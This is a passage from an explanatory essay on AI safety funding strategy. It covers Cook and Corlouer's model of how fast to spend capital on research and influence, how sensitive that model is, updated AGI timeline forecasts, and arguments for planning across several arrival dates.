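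### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

The model behind Cook and Corlouer's recommendation to spend 5% to 35% of capital a year includes growth, competition for influence and uncertainty about the date. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety, M, and divides each year's spending between research, x, and influence over AI developers, y. Three stocks change over time:

M' = i × M − x − y

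K' = x^0.3 − 0.03 × K

I' = y^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

The return on money, i, starts at 20% a year and falls toward 8.5%. K is the stock of safety research, as before. Influence, I, is easier to gain for a funder who already has some. The factor c is the influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook guessed that c had fallen to 0.6 by 2022 and would eventually fall to 0.02 as more groups compete to influence AI.

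Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, P:

P = (w × K^0.3 + (1 − w) × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The weight w sets how much research matters compared with influence, and each can partly make up for a lack of the other. If AGI arrives now, the chance that it goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−l × (P − P₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. P₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds of success, and l sets how steep the curve is around that point. Extra preparedness helps most near P₀ and very little far below or above it. The funder maximises the chance of success averaged over all possible arrival dates, with later successes discounted by 2% a year.

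The table gives the best average spending between 2022 and 2030, as a share of capital per year. The figures in brackets are the relative gain in the chance of success over spending a constant 4% a year. Easy, medium and hard safety mean that the chance of success would have been 25%, 10% and 4%, respectively, if AGI had arrived in 2022. Two cells contain a range because Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure.

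| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38%) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 6% to 8% (6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5% to 9% (2%) |

When safety is hard and AGI is probably far off, the funder starts on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where extra work barely helps. Its best plan is then to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part. A funder with ten times as much money can get there sooner and should spend a much larger share each year.

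The brackets show that the schedule matters little in some cases. For example, if safety is hard and the median date is 2050, the best plan improves on the constant 4% by less than 2%.

### How sensitive the schedule is

Spending should be faster if the discount rate is higher or if returns to extra spending diminish more slowly. One reader thought Cook and Corlouer's 2% discount rate was far too high for catastrophes unrelated to AI, and a lower rate would favour more saving. Spending also rises if research is much easier or much harder to run in parallel than they assumed. They had no explanation for the rise when it is harder.

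The discounted chance of success rises less than proportionally with the amount of money. It is 32% with the full $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed, 22% with half as much, and 67% with ten times as much. The halved budget is relevant because Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy removed more than half of the wealth they counted.

Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a period when the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive. If the funder can spend 10% of its remaining money over the last six months, the chance of success rises by 36% in relative terms. They expected late money to do little for research, since doubling it adds only 3.5% to the rate of progress. Even so, the best plan with a fire alarm is to spend more in the years before it than without one.

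The model's depreciation rate of 3% a year seems to rest on a mistake. To choose a rate, Cook guessed that 1% to 30% of research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. He seems to have spread this loss over 38 years instead of 28. Over 28 years, the guess implies a rate of 4% to 16%, so 3% is below even the optimistic end of the range. Because the guess is about how much research would stay relevant, the 3% also already includes the effect of nearsightedness.

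Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats research by other people. If governments and universities do a lot of safety research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also leaves out the possibility that influence could delay AGI.

In an alternative version, the funder's people, skills, trust and money form one stock of capacity, which grows by 40% a year at first and by 20% later. The funder can use capacity for direct work, which loses value at 50% a year. The best plan uses at most about 3% of capacity a year if the median date is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030.

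In this version, direct work peaks after the year AGI is most likely to arrive, and the same reader asked whether this showed that the model was wrong. The peak comes so late because the model assumes that capacity keeps growing quickly for decades. In the discussion of the once-a-decade model, similar reasoning led to a plan of pure recruitment until 2050. If growth levels off, as Ord expects, funders have much less reason to wait.

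Cook later ran the main model with random values for nearly all of its inputs. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, but these rates may be a better guide than the 35%, because they work reasonably well across many assumptions.

### Old dates and current forecasts

These papers use old forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. In October 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of 2040 for AGI and a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2030.

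Many forecasts have since moved closer. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) considers when AI will be transformative, meaning powerful enough to take over from humanity if its goals are wrong, or to double the pace of technological progress. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who gives a 28% chance of this before January 2029, 35% in the next four years, 13% in the four years after that and 24% later. Ord thought in July that it was probably a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

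Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely to arrive before 2035 than later, which reverses one of Cotton-Barratt's inputs. The researchers Cotton-Barratt asked thought AI was about a fifth as likely to arrive in his early period, which ended in 2035, as in the later period. Kokotajlo puts the chance of arrival before 2035 at 63% or more, which makes it at least 1.7 times as likely as a later arrival.

Cook and Corlouer's table is better read by years remaining than by date. The first row's median of 2030 was eight years away when they wrote in 2022, which would be 2034 today. Kokotajlo's median is about 2031 and Ord's is roughly 2036, so both are closer to the first row than to the second. The recommended spending in the first row is 25% to 35% of capital a year, although the budget and the amount of existing research have changed since 2022.

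Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much planning for the wrong date lowers the chance of success. A funder who is almost sure of a 2039 median, then correctly switches to a 2027 median and its spending schedule, raises the chance of success by 35% to 40% in relative terms. The opposite correction raises it by about 20%. If safety is hard, however, the worst mistake is being wrongly confident of an early date. Changing the probability of either forecast by less than ten percentage points makes almost no difference, so funders gain little from refining a forecast that is already roughly right.

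### Planning for several dates

Forethought challenges the idea that everyone should give early dates the most attention. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a few people would be less likely to end up with most of the power. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 times as many percentage points as work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable.

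Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet this condition, but that funders probably do not, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars by 2027. Funders with more time can build organisations, train people and perhaps pay for AI systems to do the research. Cotton-Barratt's formula doesn't account for this difference between researchers and funders, because it counts units of work and donors need time to turn money into work.

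In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues against planning for any single date. Writing a book or founding an organisation might have a one-in-five chance of finishing too late, but it would still keep 80% of its expected value. He believes people working on AI risk already prepare heavily for early dates, so they may be neglecting projects that take years to produce results.

One reader replied that most people should still focus on early dates, because work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI arrives later, while work aimed at later dates is less often useful if AI arrives early. The reader gave a 50% chance to full automation of AI research within five years. The reader and the original argument could both be right, but about different kinds of spending. A test for today's models is useful immediately and may help later, but a programme that recruits high-school students does almost nothing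 to reduce a danger three years away.

Funders may also have to commit to a plan before they know how well safety research works. Gan tested giving safety research fixed shares of an AI company's computing power and looked for the share that minimised the largest possible regret. Regret here is the gap between the company's result and the best result available to someone who knew how well the research works. Committing early to a fixed share made the result only slightly worse in most of the cases he tried. The loss was larger when safety research might also make the models more capable, because the company then did not know which plans it would have the resources to carry out.

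The interview with Ord lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as a common mistake. A plan designed to avoid a bad result at any possible date can give up a lot of value at the most likely ones. For example, a donor with $10 million could give $1 million to each of ten scenarios so as never to regret ignoring one, but this would underfund three of them if those three were far more likely than the rest and could each have used $3 million well.
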